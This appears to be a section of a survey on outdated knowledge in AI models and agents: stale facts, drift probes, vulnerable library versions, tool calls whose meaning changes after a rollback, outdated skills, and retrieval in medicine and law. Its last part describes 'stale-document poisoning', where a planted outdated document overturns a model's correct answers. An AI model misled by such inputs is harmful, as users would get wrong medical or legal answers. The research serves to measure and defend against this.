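### Knowing about a change without using it

The most detailed results on current models come from testing them on one event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished its districts, and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Official tables show where every old ward went, so the right answers are hard to dispute. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses are now in. For example, a commune in the former province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu now belongs to Ho Chi Minh City.

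Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing the reform if it named the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models passed, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When the question did not mention the reorganisation, 14 of the 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month brought six models to 100%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

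Putting today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) worked less well. In a follow-up test of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Each model answered 80 questions only once, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district may seem to ask about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, which supports this explanation for those two models. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

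The score also depends on the scoring rule. Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the plain questions under the strict rule, which accepts an answer only if it names the new province and no other. Yet 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. A person reading such an answer would learn of the change, but a delivery program that takes the first name it finds would use the wrong province.

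*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four small models, using 8,746 changes of officeholder. The models preferred the older name for 4% to 10% of the changes where they could produce the newer one. Adding a date to the question led them to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases.

Such answers are not strictly stale by the interval test, but they are just as outdated for the user, and a later cutoff does not reliably prevent them. Among 13 Claude models, the four oldest lacked knowledge of the Vietnamese reform. The nine newer ones had it, but without a hint in the question, seven of them gave the new province alone for at most 10% of wards. Benchmark questions that don't mention the change will therefore make some knowledge look missing when the model has it, while questions that do mention it will lead to overestimates of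 how often users get the current answer.

### Looking for drift inside the model

All these tests need someone to know the current answer. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect outdated knowledge from a model's internal activity instead. In symbols, their definition of drift is

drifted(φ, θ) if and only if a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, now)

where φ is a fact, θ a model, τ that model's cutoff and a* the right answer at a given date. "Now" is 27 April 2026, when they copied the timelines from Wikidata. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, each of which names a year. A question counts as drifted if the right answer for that year took effect after the cutoff. They then sorted the answers of six models into five main states.

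| State | Drifted? | What the model names |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who had left before the cutoff |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the timeline |

The labels are confusing because the state with "stale" in its name is not the one that fits the interval test. In the port authority example, "Brown" is obsolete-current and "Adams" is stale-recall. On drifted questions, every model confabulated more often than it named a former holder. Llama-2, the model with the oldest cutoff, confabulated 864 times and named a former holder 355 times.

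To look inside, Elbadry and colleagues used linear probes. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word. They recorded h at the start of each answer and trained a simple classifier on it:

ŷ = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that drifted questions get high scores. The researchers held back a fifth of the facts for testing, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

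The researchers report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes initially scored 0.94–0.98, but these figures are inflated because a probe can do well just by picking up the year in the question. An answer can only drift after the cutoff, so a question about 2025 is far more likely to be drifted than one about 2012. When the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the range fell to 0.83–0.95. Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, from 0.96 to 0.83.

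Methods that look for uncertainty or error did little better than chance on the same task, with averages from 0.49 to 0.57. One common method flags answers for which the model spreads its probability over many words. At a typical threshold, it missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, and the model was more confident in 31% of them than in its median correct answer. Asking the model again doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat the same outdated name.

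No model contains a record of events after its training data ends, so the probe must be detecting something that tends to accompany change. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects competition between several possible holders. To show that it depends on the model and not just the question, they gave two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because each model has its own probe and the same year may fall after one model's cutoff but before the other's, so dates could still contribute to the difference in scores.

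The models seem to make little use of the signal. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% of answers from two other models. Elbadry and colleagues recommend that deployed systems read the signal directly. That requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed model don't have. The evidence so far also covers only four kinds of fact and models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A probe for drift may also miss cases where a model knows the newer answer but gives the older one. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector for such cases and got an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66.

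### What the scores leave out

Nearly all these tests ask directly for the fact that has changed. People using an agent usually ask for something else that depends on that fact, such as a list of speakers. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) compares the two kinds of request on eight agents with web search. A direct request might ask whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect version asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. It includes an indirect request only if the model, without search, recommended the dead person in all three attempts.

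With the developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 points lower for indirect requests. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.5% to 69%, and GPT-5.4 from 100% to 92%. In a common test setup that recorded every search, most failures on deaths occurred because the agent never searched for the relevant information. The drop was only 15 points for people who had left an office, perhaps because models more readily check facts that often change. These models are older than the newest ones in the Vietnamese study, so current agents may do better.

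This comes closer to measuring what an agent does, but the output is still a recommendation that nobody carries out. The benchmarks also test a narrow range of facts. Their builders favour officeholders, coaches and company owners because Wikidata has dates for them. Recall varies so much between subjects that a score on these facts is weak evidence of what a model knows about dose limits or software settings. *When Facts Change* (2025) tests knowledge closer to what agents use at work, with questions about disease outbreaks and changes to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

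A drift benchmark usually can't show how common outdated answers are in practice. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, starts from 5,839 facts and keeps 892, all of which changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. According to its documentation, the results should not be used to estimate prevalence. To get such an estimate, a team would have to sample the facts its own agent relies on.

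A test of safety would also need to weight facts by how likely they are to have changed and how much the answer depends on them. Phukan and colleagues recommend that agents use both criteria to decide what to verify. The test would need to grade harm too, as Rabanser and colleagues do for rule violations, because a drift benchmark records one formerly correct answer whether the agent puts Brown's name on an invitation or emails Brown the port authority's security plan.

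## Deprecated interfaces, vulnerable library versions and changed tools

Software is one of the few fields where researchers can observe the effects of a model's outdated knowledge as well as test for it. They can run the code a model writes and check the libraries it uses against public lists of known vulnerabilities.

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of code that other people maintain. A program uses a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions it can call and the inputs they take. Maintainers publish a library in numbered versions, and they usually deprecate a function before removing it. A deprecated function still works, but new code should use something else. For example, the maintainers of the machine-learning library PyTorch have deprecated `torch.svd` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd` (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Use a Cannon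 to Kill a Fly*).

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, and a separate rating grades each flaw's severity from low to critical. A published version of a library normally never changes, but it can go from a sensible choice to a bad one within a day when someone publishes a flaw in it.

### Three ways for old code to fail

Sometimes old code no longer runs, and the programmer sees an error. For example, Python 3.12 removed a component called distutils, so many older libraries that depend on it no longer install. Programs that call a commercial language model fail even more abruptly. *When the Model Retires*, a 2026 study of model shutdowns, explains that every request fails on the day the provider switches a model off.

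Old code can also be insecure even when it runs correctly. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that recommended version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which installs with no warning but has seven known vulnerabilities.

A failure is hardest to notice when a call is still valid but its meaning has changed. The tool reports success but does something other than what the agent expected.

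A simple checker can catch many of the visible failures. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed tools' input fields, added outdated examples to their descriptions and put similar tools beside them. These changes made a small model fail 67 tasks it had previously got right. In 65 of them, the model's call was invalid or incomplete, so software could reject it and ask for another attempt, which recovered 52 of the 67 tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about changed meanings because the researchers deliberately kept what each tool did the same.

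### Old versions with known vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow from 2020 to 2025, covering 267 Python libraries. In one condition, the model had to write a version number beside each library it imported. In the other, it listed the libraries in a requirements file, as programmers usually do. The researchers then checked every version against a vulnerability database from February 2026.

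When the models wrote version numbers beside the imports, 33% to 46% of the library versions had at least one known vulnerability, depending on the model. Between 37% and 56% of the tasks contained at least one such version. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a high or critical rating.

These figures don't measure the risk in everyday programming, because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and gave rare libraries more weight than they have in practice. Not all the vulnerable versions are outdated, either. The most common one, Django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across all ten models, although it came out in January 2026, after the cutoffs of nearly all of them. These entries probably appear because the researchers filled in the newest release wherever a model named no version.

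That rule makes the requirements files a useful comparison. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of the libraries in these files, so its result mostly reflects how often the newest releases are vulnerable. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version. In the last two columns, the models again wrote version numbers beside the imports, this time with some help.

| Model | Version beside each import | Requirements file | Told to avoid known vulnerabilities | Given a list of safer versions |
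|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 28.1% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 33.8% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 30.6% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 35.6% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 36.9% | 49.4% | 15.8% |

The first two columns differ by 17 to 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, which seldom named versions in the requirements file. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the models' own version numbers add to the risk.

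Telling a model to avoid vulnerable versions hardly helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse. The models had no access to a vulnerability database, so they could only guess which versions the instruction ruled out. Supplying a list of safer versions worked much better but did not remove the problem, partly because every version of some libraries had a known flaw and partly because the models added libraries that weren't on the list. Another option is to check the version after the model has chosen it, as in *YUL* (2026), a system that blocks outdated dependencies.

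Many of the vulnerable versions would have done no damage because the code failed first. When library versions were given beside the imports, GPT-5.4's code installed and passed an automatic check for mismatched functions in 63.2% of tasks, the highest share of any model. But in 26.3% of tasks, its code passed these checks and contained a vulnerable version, also the highest share. MiniMax-M2.5's code passed in only 19.7% of tasks, and in 7.6% it both passed and contained a vulnerable version. As models get better at writing code that runs, errors will expose fewer of their insecure choices.

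Agents that work in real projects seem to make safer choices than these prompted models. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) covers 117,062 changes that agents and people made to the libraries projects use, in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases and people in 1.6%. A patched version was already available in about 87% of those vulnerable cases. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, because 36.8% required a move to a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for people.

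Agents also have fewer chances to make this mistake than the prompted experiment suggests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new library. When agents did add one, they specified a version 75% of the time.

Al Hasan and Biswas found no incident reports about insecure library versions, but agents evidently choose them occasionally. A rate of 2.5% would still produce a lot of vulnerable software if agents make millions of changes, but it is far below the 37% to 56% of tasks in the prompted experiment.

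### Why a later cutoff is not enough

Wang and colleagues checked whether the vulnerabilities in the library versions each model chose were published before or after the model's training cutoff. Between 72% and 91% of the distinct vulnerabilities were already public before the cutoff. By the interval test, most of these recommendations are therefore not stale in the strict sense. Like the answer "Adams" in the port authority example, they were already wrong when training ended.

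The models also generally named old versions. For every model, the median release date of the versions it named was 9 to 31 months before its cutoff. Different models often named the same version. For example, requests, a library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the version labels for it were 2.31.0.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text about each version. A version released three years before the cutoff has had time to accumulate in tutorials, forum answers and requirements files, while one released in the month before appears in hardly any. A language model learns which text is likely to follow other text, so after a library's name it tends to produce the version number it has seen most often. Even if the training data includes a security notice about that version, the number remains just as common. The researchers did not inspect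 the training data, so this is an inference, but it explains why models from different companies specify the same versions.

If it is right, a later cutoff alone will not fix the problem. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff of the ten models, January 2026, and the largest gap. Its median version dates from June 2023, a month earlier than that of Kimi-K2.5, whose cutoff was April 2024. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because neither developer publishes a cutoff, and the researchers got both cutoffs by asking the models. GPT-5.4 has an official cutoff of August 2025, but its median version was about 16 months older.

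Training on newer data lets a model recall newer software versions, but each new version starts with very little text about it, while the text about old versions remains. Developers could train models to prefer recent or secure versions, but adding more months of text won't necessarily create that preference.

### Correcting deprecated functions

Models also suggest deprecated functions. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions were deprecated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 25% to 38% from tests on eight Python libraries. These figures are historical and don't describe the best current models. They also come from code completion, in which a model continues a piece of code without running it. An agent that runs its code may see a deprecation warning and correct itself.

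Giving the model the right information is the simplest remedy. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write examples using the new functions. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the examples adopted it at least in part, and 42.6% of those ran. With full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.4%. Outdated knowledge was only part of the problem. Of the examples that did not adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function and 42.1% omitted the required function. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were much less capable than the best models of 2026.

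Lin and colleagues tried to correct the model itself through model editing, which changes selected weights or adds a small component in order to replace one piece of knowledge. They tested ten methods on three small models, using more than 70 deprecated functions. Let f be the original model and fₑ the edited one. A good edit has to satisfy two conditions:

fₑ(x) = y for code x that should continue with the new function y

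fₑ(u) = f(u) for unrelated code u

The edit should also work for other code that needs the same function. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters). AdaLoRA adjusts the model's attention modules, the parts that relate words to each other, while GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory. When the model produces a deprecated name, ReplaceAPI swaps in the new one and lets the model continue, without editing the model itself.

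| Method | New function in the edited case | Whole line correct in the edited case | New function in other code | Same function as before in unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 60.4% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 63.9% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 55.5% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 22.8% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

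AdaLoRA taught the model the new function but changed its behaviour in about half of the unrelated cases. GRACE had almost no side effects, but the correction barely carried over to other code. To reduce AdaLoRA's side effects, Lin and colleagues designed AdaLoRA-L, which edits only the layers that matter for the function being updated and skips those that matter for every function. It still changed the model's answer in about 12% of unrelated cases. ReplaceAPI got the function's name right more often, but the rest of the line was often wrong because the new function may take different inputs.

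A related approach, unlearning, makes a model less likely to use the old function without prescribing a replacement. This suits programming, where several functions may do the job. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared eight unlearning methods on three small models. Some methods suppressed the deprecated functions strongly but disrupted other code, and others did less of both. The best compromise was Gradient Difference, which trains the model away from the old examples while training it to keep others.

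Functions that maintainers deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it. A company most needs a correction for these later deprecations, because it can't rely on the original training data. A company that uses a closed model cannot edit the weights, so for most agents the practical choices are to supply current documentation or to check the code afterwards.

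### A valid call that changes its meaning

The previous examples concern knowledge in a model's weights. An agent can also cause harm after correctly understanding a tool's current description, if the tool changes before the call arrives. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports an example in GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work with code on GitHub.

One of its tools, `create_repository`, creates a place to store a project's code. The agent has to supply a name and can also set a field called `private`. If the agent leaves this field out, version 1.4 of the server creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one, which anyone can read. Both versions accept the same call:

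`create_repository {name: "project-x"}`

Suppose the server is running version 1.4. The agent reads the description, sees that new repositories are private unless it asks for something else, and correctly omits the field. The call then waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, the operators find a fault in version 1.4 and carry out a rollback, which means that they reinstall the previous version. The person approves the call, the software sends it to the usual address, and version 1.3 creates a public repository. Neither the call nor the approval has changed, but the program that interprets the call has. (A person may also withdraw an approval while a call is waiting, which is a separate problem.)

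By the interval test, the agent's belief about the default was true when the agent read the description and false when the call took effect. The belief became false because the tool reverted to an older version, so an agent that has learned only to distrust old information would have no reason to doubt it.

Kim and Kang reproduced this with four copies of the real server behind one stable address. They replaced version 1.4 with version 1.3 while calls were waiting, and every waiting call became a request for a public repository. The fault also occurred without a rollback. When two copies of each version shared the work at random, every call that an agent had prepared for version 1.4 but that reached version 1.3 had the same result. All these requests went to local recorders, so no repository became public. The experiments show that the fault can occur with real software, but they didn't measure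 how often it does.

It might seem enough to compare the tool's description before the call runs with the one the agent read. For `create_repository` this would work, because the two descriptions differ. Kim and Kang found other tools for which it would not:

- Two versions of a reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, have the same relevant description. Given the same input, the older one treats part of it as a command option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects it.
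- One version of the database tool DBHub changed a database even in read-only mode. A later version rejects the same call.

The agent could also set `private: true` every time, which kept the repository private under both versions. Setting options explicitly is a good habit where the field exists and someone has thought about the default, but it doesn't always work. An older version of Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud has no working option to turn off public network access, so setting it has no effect.

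### Tying a call to the program that gave it meaning

Kim and Kang's solution, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the agent was looking at when it prepared the call. The software may send the call to that version or to one named successor, which it must also record at that moment. Let Aᵢ(t) be the set of versions that may carry out call i at time t, and let A⁰ᵢ be the set recorded when the agent prepared it. For any later time t₂ ≥ t₁,

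Aᵢ(t₂) ⊆ Aᵢ(t₁) ⊆ A⁰ᵢ

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so the set of versions available to the call can shrink but never grow. If the operators withdraw a version, the call can no longer use it. If they install another version later, the call can't use it unless the agent prepares the call again, even if that version is safe.

A successor needs to pass a second test before the software may record it. For version e and call i, let S(e, i) be a list of everything relevant that the version might do with this particular call, and let Cᵢ be what the user has permitted. The test is

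actual effects of e on i ⊆ S(e, i) ⊆ Cᵢ

For the call that omits `private`, Cᵢ allows at most a private repository. Version 1.3 fails because its list includes a public one. It passes for a call with `private: true`, but even then it can take over only after the original version has finished all its work and shut down. A last check just before the action confirms that the call has reached the intended program.

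Kim and Kang compared this rule with simpler ones. They prepared six calls under version 1.4, three with `private: true` and three without it, then shut that version down and left version 1.3 running.

| Rule | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without it completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse version 1.3 for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
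| Accept version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Checking each call was as safe as refusing them all, and it saved half of the work. The experiment is tiny, but more repetitions would add little because the outcome follows directly from the rule. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call on cloud servers when calls arrived one at a time.

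The weak point is the list of possible effects. Software derives it from the tool's source code using a profile that an expert writes for that tool, and the guarantee holds only if the profile leaves nothing out. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 releases. The software produced the list without further work for 29 releases, but the code in the other three had changed so much that a person had to check them. A company with hundreds of tools would need many more profiles, though it needs none for the first half of the rule, which ties each call to its original version.

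The rule also assumes that operators register every change, but many tools depend on outside services whose operators have no reason to do so. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently although their version numbers stayed the same. The paper's remedy is to store a tool's responses when a company first approves it and to repeat some of the requests before use. This catches behaviour changes that a description would not reveal, but only if one of the requests triggers them. In a separate experiment with deliberately altered tools, two of the changes did not affect the response to any stored request, so those tools always passed.

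### Written procedures that go out of date

Agents often store instructions, which developers call skills, for recurring jobs such as deploying a website or setting up tests. A skill may mention dozens of addresses, version numbers and settings, any of which can later change.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents DriftBench, a benchmark built from such skills. It has 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, something the skill depends on has changed. Of these changes, 174 came from a language model and 107 from real software records. The other 599 pairs test for false alarms. Some change only the formatting, and 250 contain a changed value that doesn't matter, such as a version number in a comment.

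This last group matters because most monitoring tools look for any change. A new version number in a comment is harmless, but the same number in an installation command may break the procedure. Automatic checks that tested every address and version they found raised false alarms in 40% of cases. A team that receives so many will probably start to ignore them.

Fan and colleagues' own tool, SkillGuard, uses a language model to identify the values a skill needs in order to work, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in the 599 pairs, which puts the true rate below about 0.6% for cases of this kind. However, this narrower check missed some known changes. It found 76% of them with the best of five language models and only 24% with the worst. It found every changed address and version number but only 60% to 67% of changed settings, deprecations and data formats.

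Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills, checking them against live sources. They had already established that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed ten. It also flagged two others, which the researchers later decided were out of date as well. The proportion of outdated skills is striking, but the sample is small, and an outdated address in a skill may cause only an error message.

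A precise warning also made repairs easier. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that "the skill is stale", it fixed 10% of the skills at the first attempt. When they told it which value had changed and where, it fixed 78%. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared and the old one was gone, so these figures don't show that the repaired skills worked. SkillGuard could not repair any of the three cases in which a service had changed how users log in, because those repairs required a new procedure, not just a new value.

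### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

When a company notices a change, it may ask an agent to repair the affected program and then test the result. The tests can rely on the same outdated assumptions as the program. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite.

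Some of these changes raise an error, such as when code calls a function that has been removed. Others change a call's result without raising an error. For example, Python 3.12 made `sum()` more accurate. Adding ten payments of 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999 in older versions and 1.0 in Python 3.12. The new result is better, but it doesn't match a total that a company calculated with an older version and stored in its ledger.

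In the main experiment, a repair consisted of choosing among prepared pieces of code, so the researchers could run every possible repair and check it against hidden requirements. A release test with typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single input based on the release note, which describes what has changed, reduced this to 6.5% without causing the test to reject more correct repairs.

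Tests on typical inputs missed 57.1% of the wrong repairs for quiet changes, compared with 29.7% for loud ones. With the additional input, they missed 8.0% and 5.3%. A typical input for `sum()` might be a list of whole numbers, on which the old and new versions agree. Only someone who has read about the change would think to test ten payments of 0.1.

The percentages depend on which wrong repairs are included. When Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs chosen because they behaved correctly on typical inputs, 16.8% of these still passed with the additional input. A language model that saw the release note but not the program could also write useful inputs. Using up to three of them per task reduced the share of wrong repairs that passed to 7.0%. The model was worse at identifying which old results were still required. When the researchers kept only the inputs whose old results it labelled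 as still required, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had wrongly rejected many of the inputs that revealed the change.

Chen and colleagues also had three models write whole programs. The next table covers only wrong programs that ran without an error on a typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs released after typical tests | After adding one input from the release note |
|---|---|---|
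| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the three models, wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are uncertain, but nearly half of those programs passed even the better test. A company that uses a strong model will have fewer bad repairs, but it may need several test inputs for each documented change to catch them.

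## Outdated documents in medicine, law and public rules

Doctors and lawyers work with rules that change, and retrieval is the usual way to give an agent the current text. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal agents, presents retrieval as the answer to expired knowledge because statutes and case law in a database are easier to update and check than a model's weights. But the database may also contain the old version of a statute, and ordinary search is bad at distinguishing it from the current one.

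Most retrieval systems rank passages by the cosine similarity between their lists of numbers and the question's:

cos(d, q) = (d · q) / (|d| |q|)

Here d is the passage's list and q is the question's, and the formula has no term for time. Two editions of a regulator's guidance that differ only in the maximum dose have almost identical lists, so a question about the dose matches both, as with the two port numbers in Yadav's example.

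An index that keeps every version also fills up with near-copies. If the software passes the five closest passages to the model and the index holds a dozen versions of the guidance, all five may be versions of the same paragraph, and the current one may not be among them. The old text can even rank higher if the question uses its wording. For example, a lawyer might ask about "Chevron deference", the doctrine that American courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The name comes from a 1984 case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, and it matches four decades of documents from before that decision.

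### What retrieval does for medical questions

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) takes its questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question. Cochrane repeats many reviews as new studies appear. Of 1,535 questions that it had reviewed more than once, the verdict on 512 had changed at some point. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

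Eight models had to label each of the 512 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict, but picking labels at random would match it a third of the time. The verdicts most often changed from "not enough information" to supported or refuted, so many of the outdated answers were too cautious rather than dangerous. The result is weak evidence that the models had memorised outdated medical knowledge.

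In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive guidelines by the same medical organisation on the same topic and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two that were never right, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two wrong ones together 2.9%. It picked the outdated option about ten times as often as the average wrong option, which chance can't explain. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated recommendation 25.3% of the time.

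Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because recent guidelines appear less often in training data than well-established ones. Wang and colleagues gave the same explanation for outdated library versions but could not inspect the data. Vladika and colleagues could inspect it for one model, OLMo 2, because its developers publish its training data. Mentions of Cochrane reviews in that data decline almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

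Both groups then tried retrieval. Vladika and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical publications, and added the first abstract from the results to the prompt. This raised five models' scores by 3 to 16 points, but only to 35 to 42 out of 100. Guan and colleagues used ToolUniverse and Biomni, two agent systems that can search the medical literature. The researchers also asked what the earlier guideline had recommended, which someone might need to know when reading old patient records for a study.

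| Model | Search system | Correct on the current guideline | Correct on the earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5's score without search is higher here than the 70.7% above, probably because this comparison leaves out unusable answers. Search improved the answers about earlier guidelines in every case, but two of the four results for current guidelines got worse. The questions name the guideline and its year, so the right document should have been easier to find than when a doctor simply asks what to prescribe. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent had found the right guideline, but a web search then added documents that disagreed with it,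 and the agent chose the wrong answer.

### When an old document overrides a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured this kind of damage directly in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official sources show that the correct answer has changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each reversal, they wrote two documents in the same format, one with the old answer and one with the current one.

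They first asked a model the question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in the input. The poisoning rate of model m is

Pₘ = (1/|Eₘ|) Σ 1[ŷₘ(qᵢ, dᵢ, t) ≠ yᵢ*]

Eₘ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly by itself, and the sum runs over that set. For each question qᵢ, dᵢ is the outdated document, t is a date after the answer changed, yᵢ* is the current answer and ŷₘ is what the model answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of the 87 medical questions right by itself, but gets 18 of those wrong after reading the outdated documents. Its poisoning rate is 18/60, or 30%. The rate excludes the 27 questions the model got wrong by itself, so it counts only errors that retrieval introduced.

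On the medical questions, an outdated document labeled only with its year overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's training knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers have good reason to write such an instruction, since retrieval is meant to override old training knowledge. Without the instruction, falsely labeling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but hardly affected Llama's.

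The next table gives the poisoning rates with the instruction for two small and two larger models. The number of questions in each group varies because each model could answer a different set of questions correctly.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
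| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

Larger models were not reliably safer, and in medicine they did worse. GPT-5.5, the most capable model in the study, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the field. A single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

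Six models received current documents for the 87 medical questions, with the instruction to follow them, and each answered at least 86 correctly. They corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier wrong answers, and no right answer became wrong, so the extra text in itself did no harm. The models tended to follow whichever document they received.

The highest rates need careful interpretation, because a model that was told to follow an outdated document is obeying the operator when it does so. The rates without that instruction better measure the model's own judgement. Outside medicine, these were 15% to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29% to 44% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so an instruction may account for some of the 74 lost answers.

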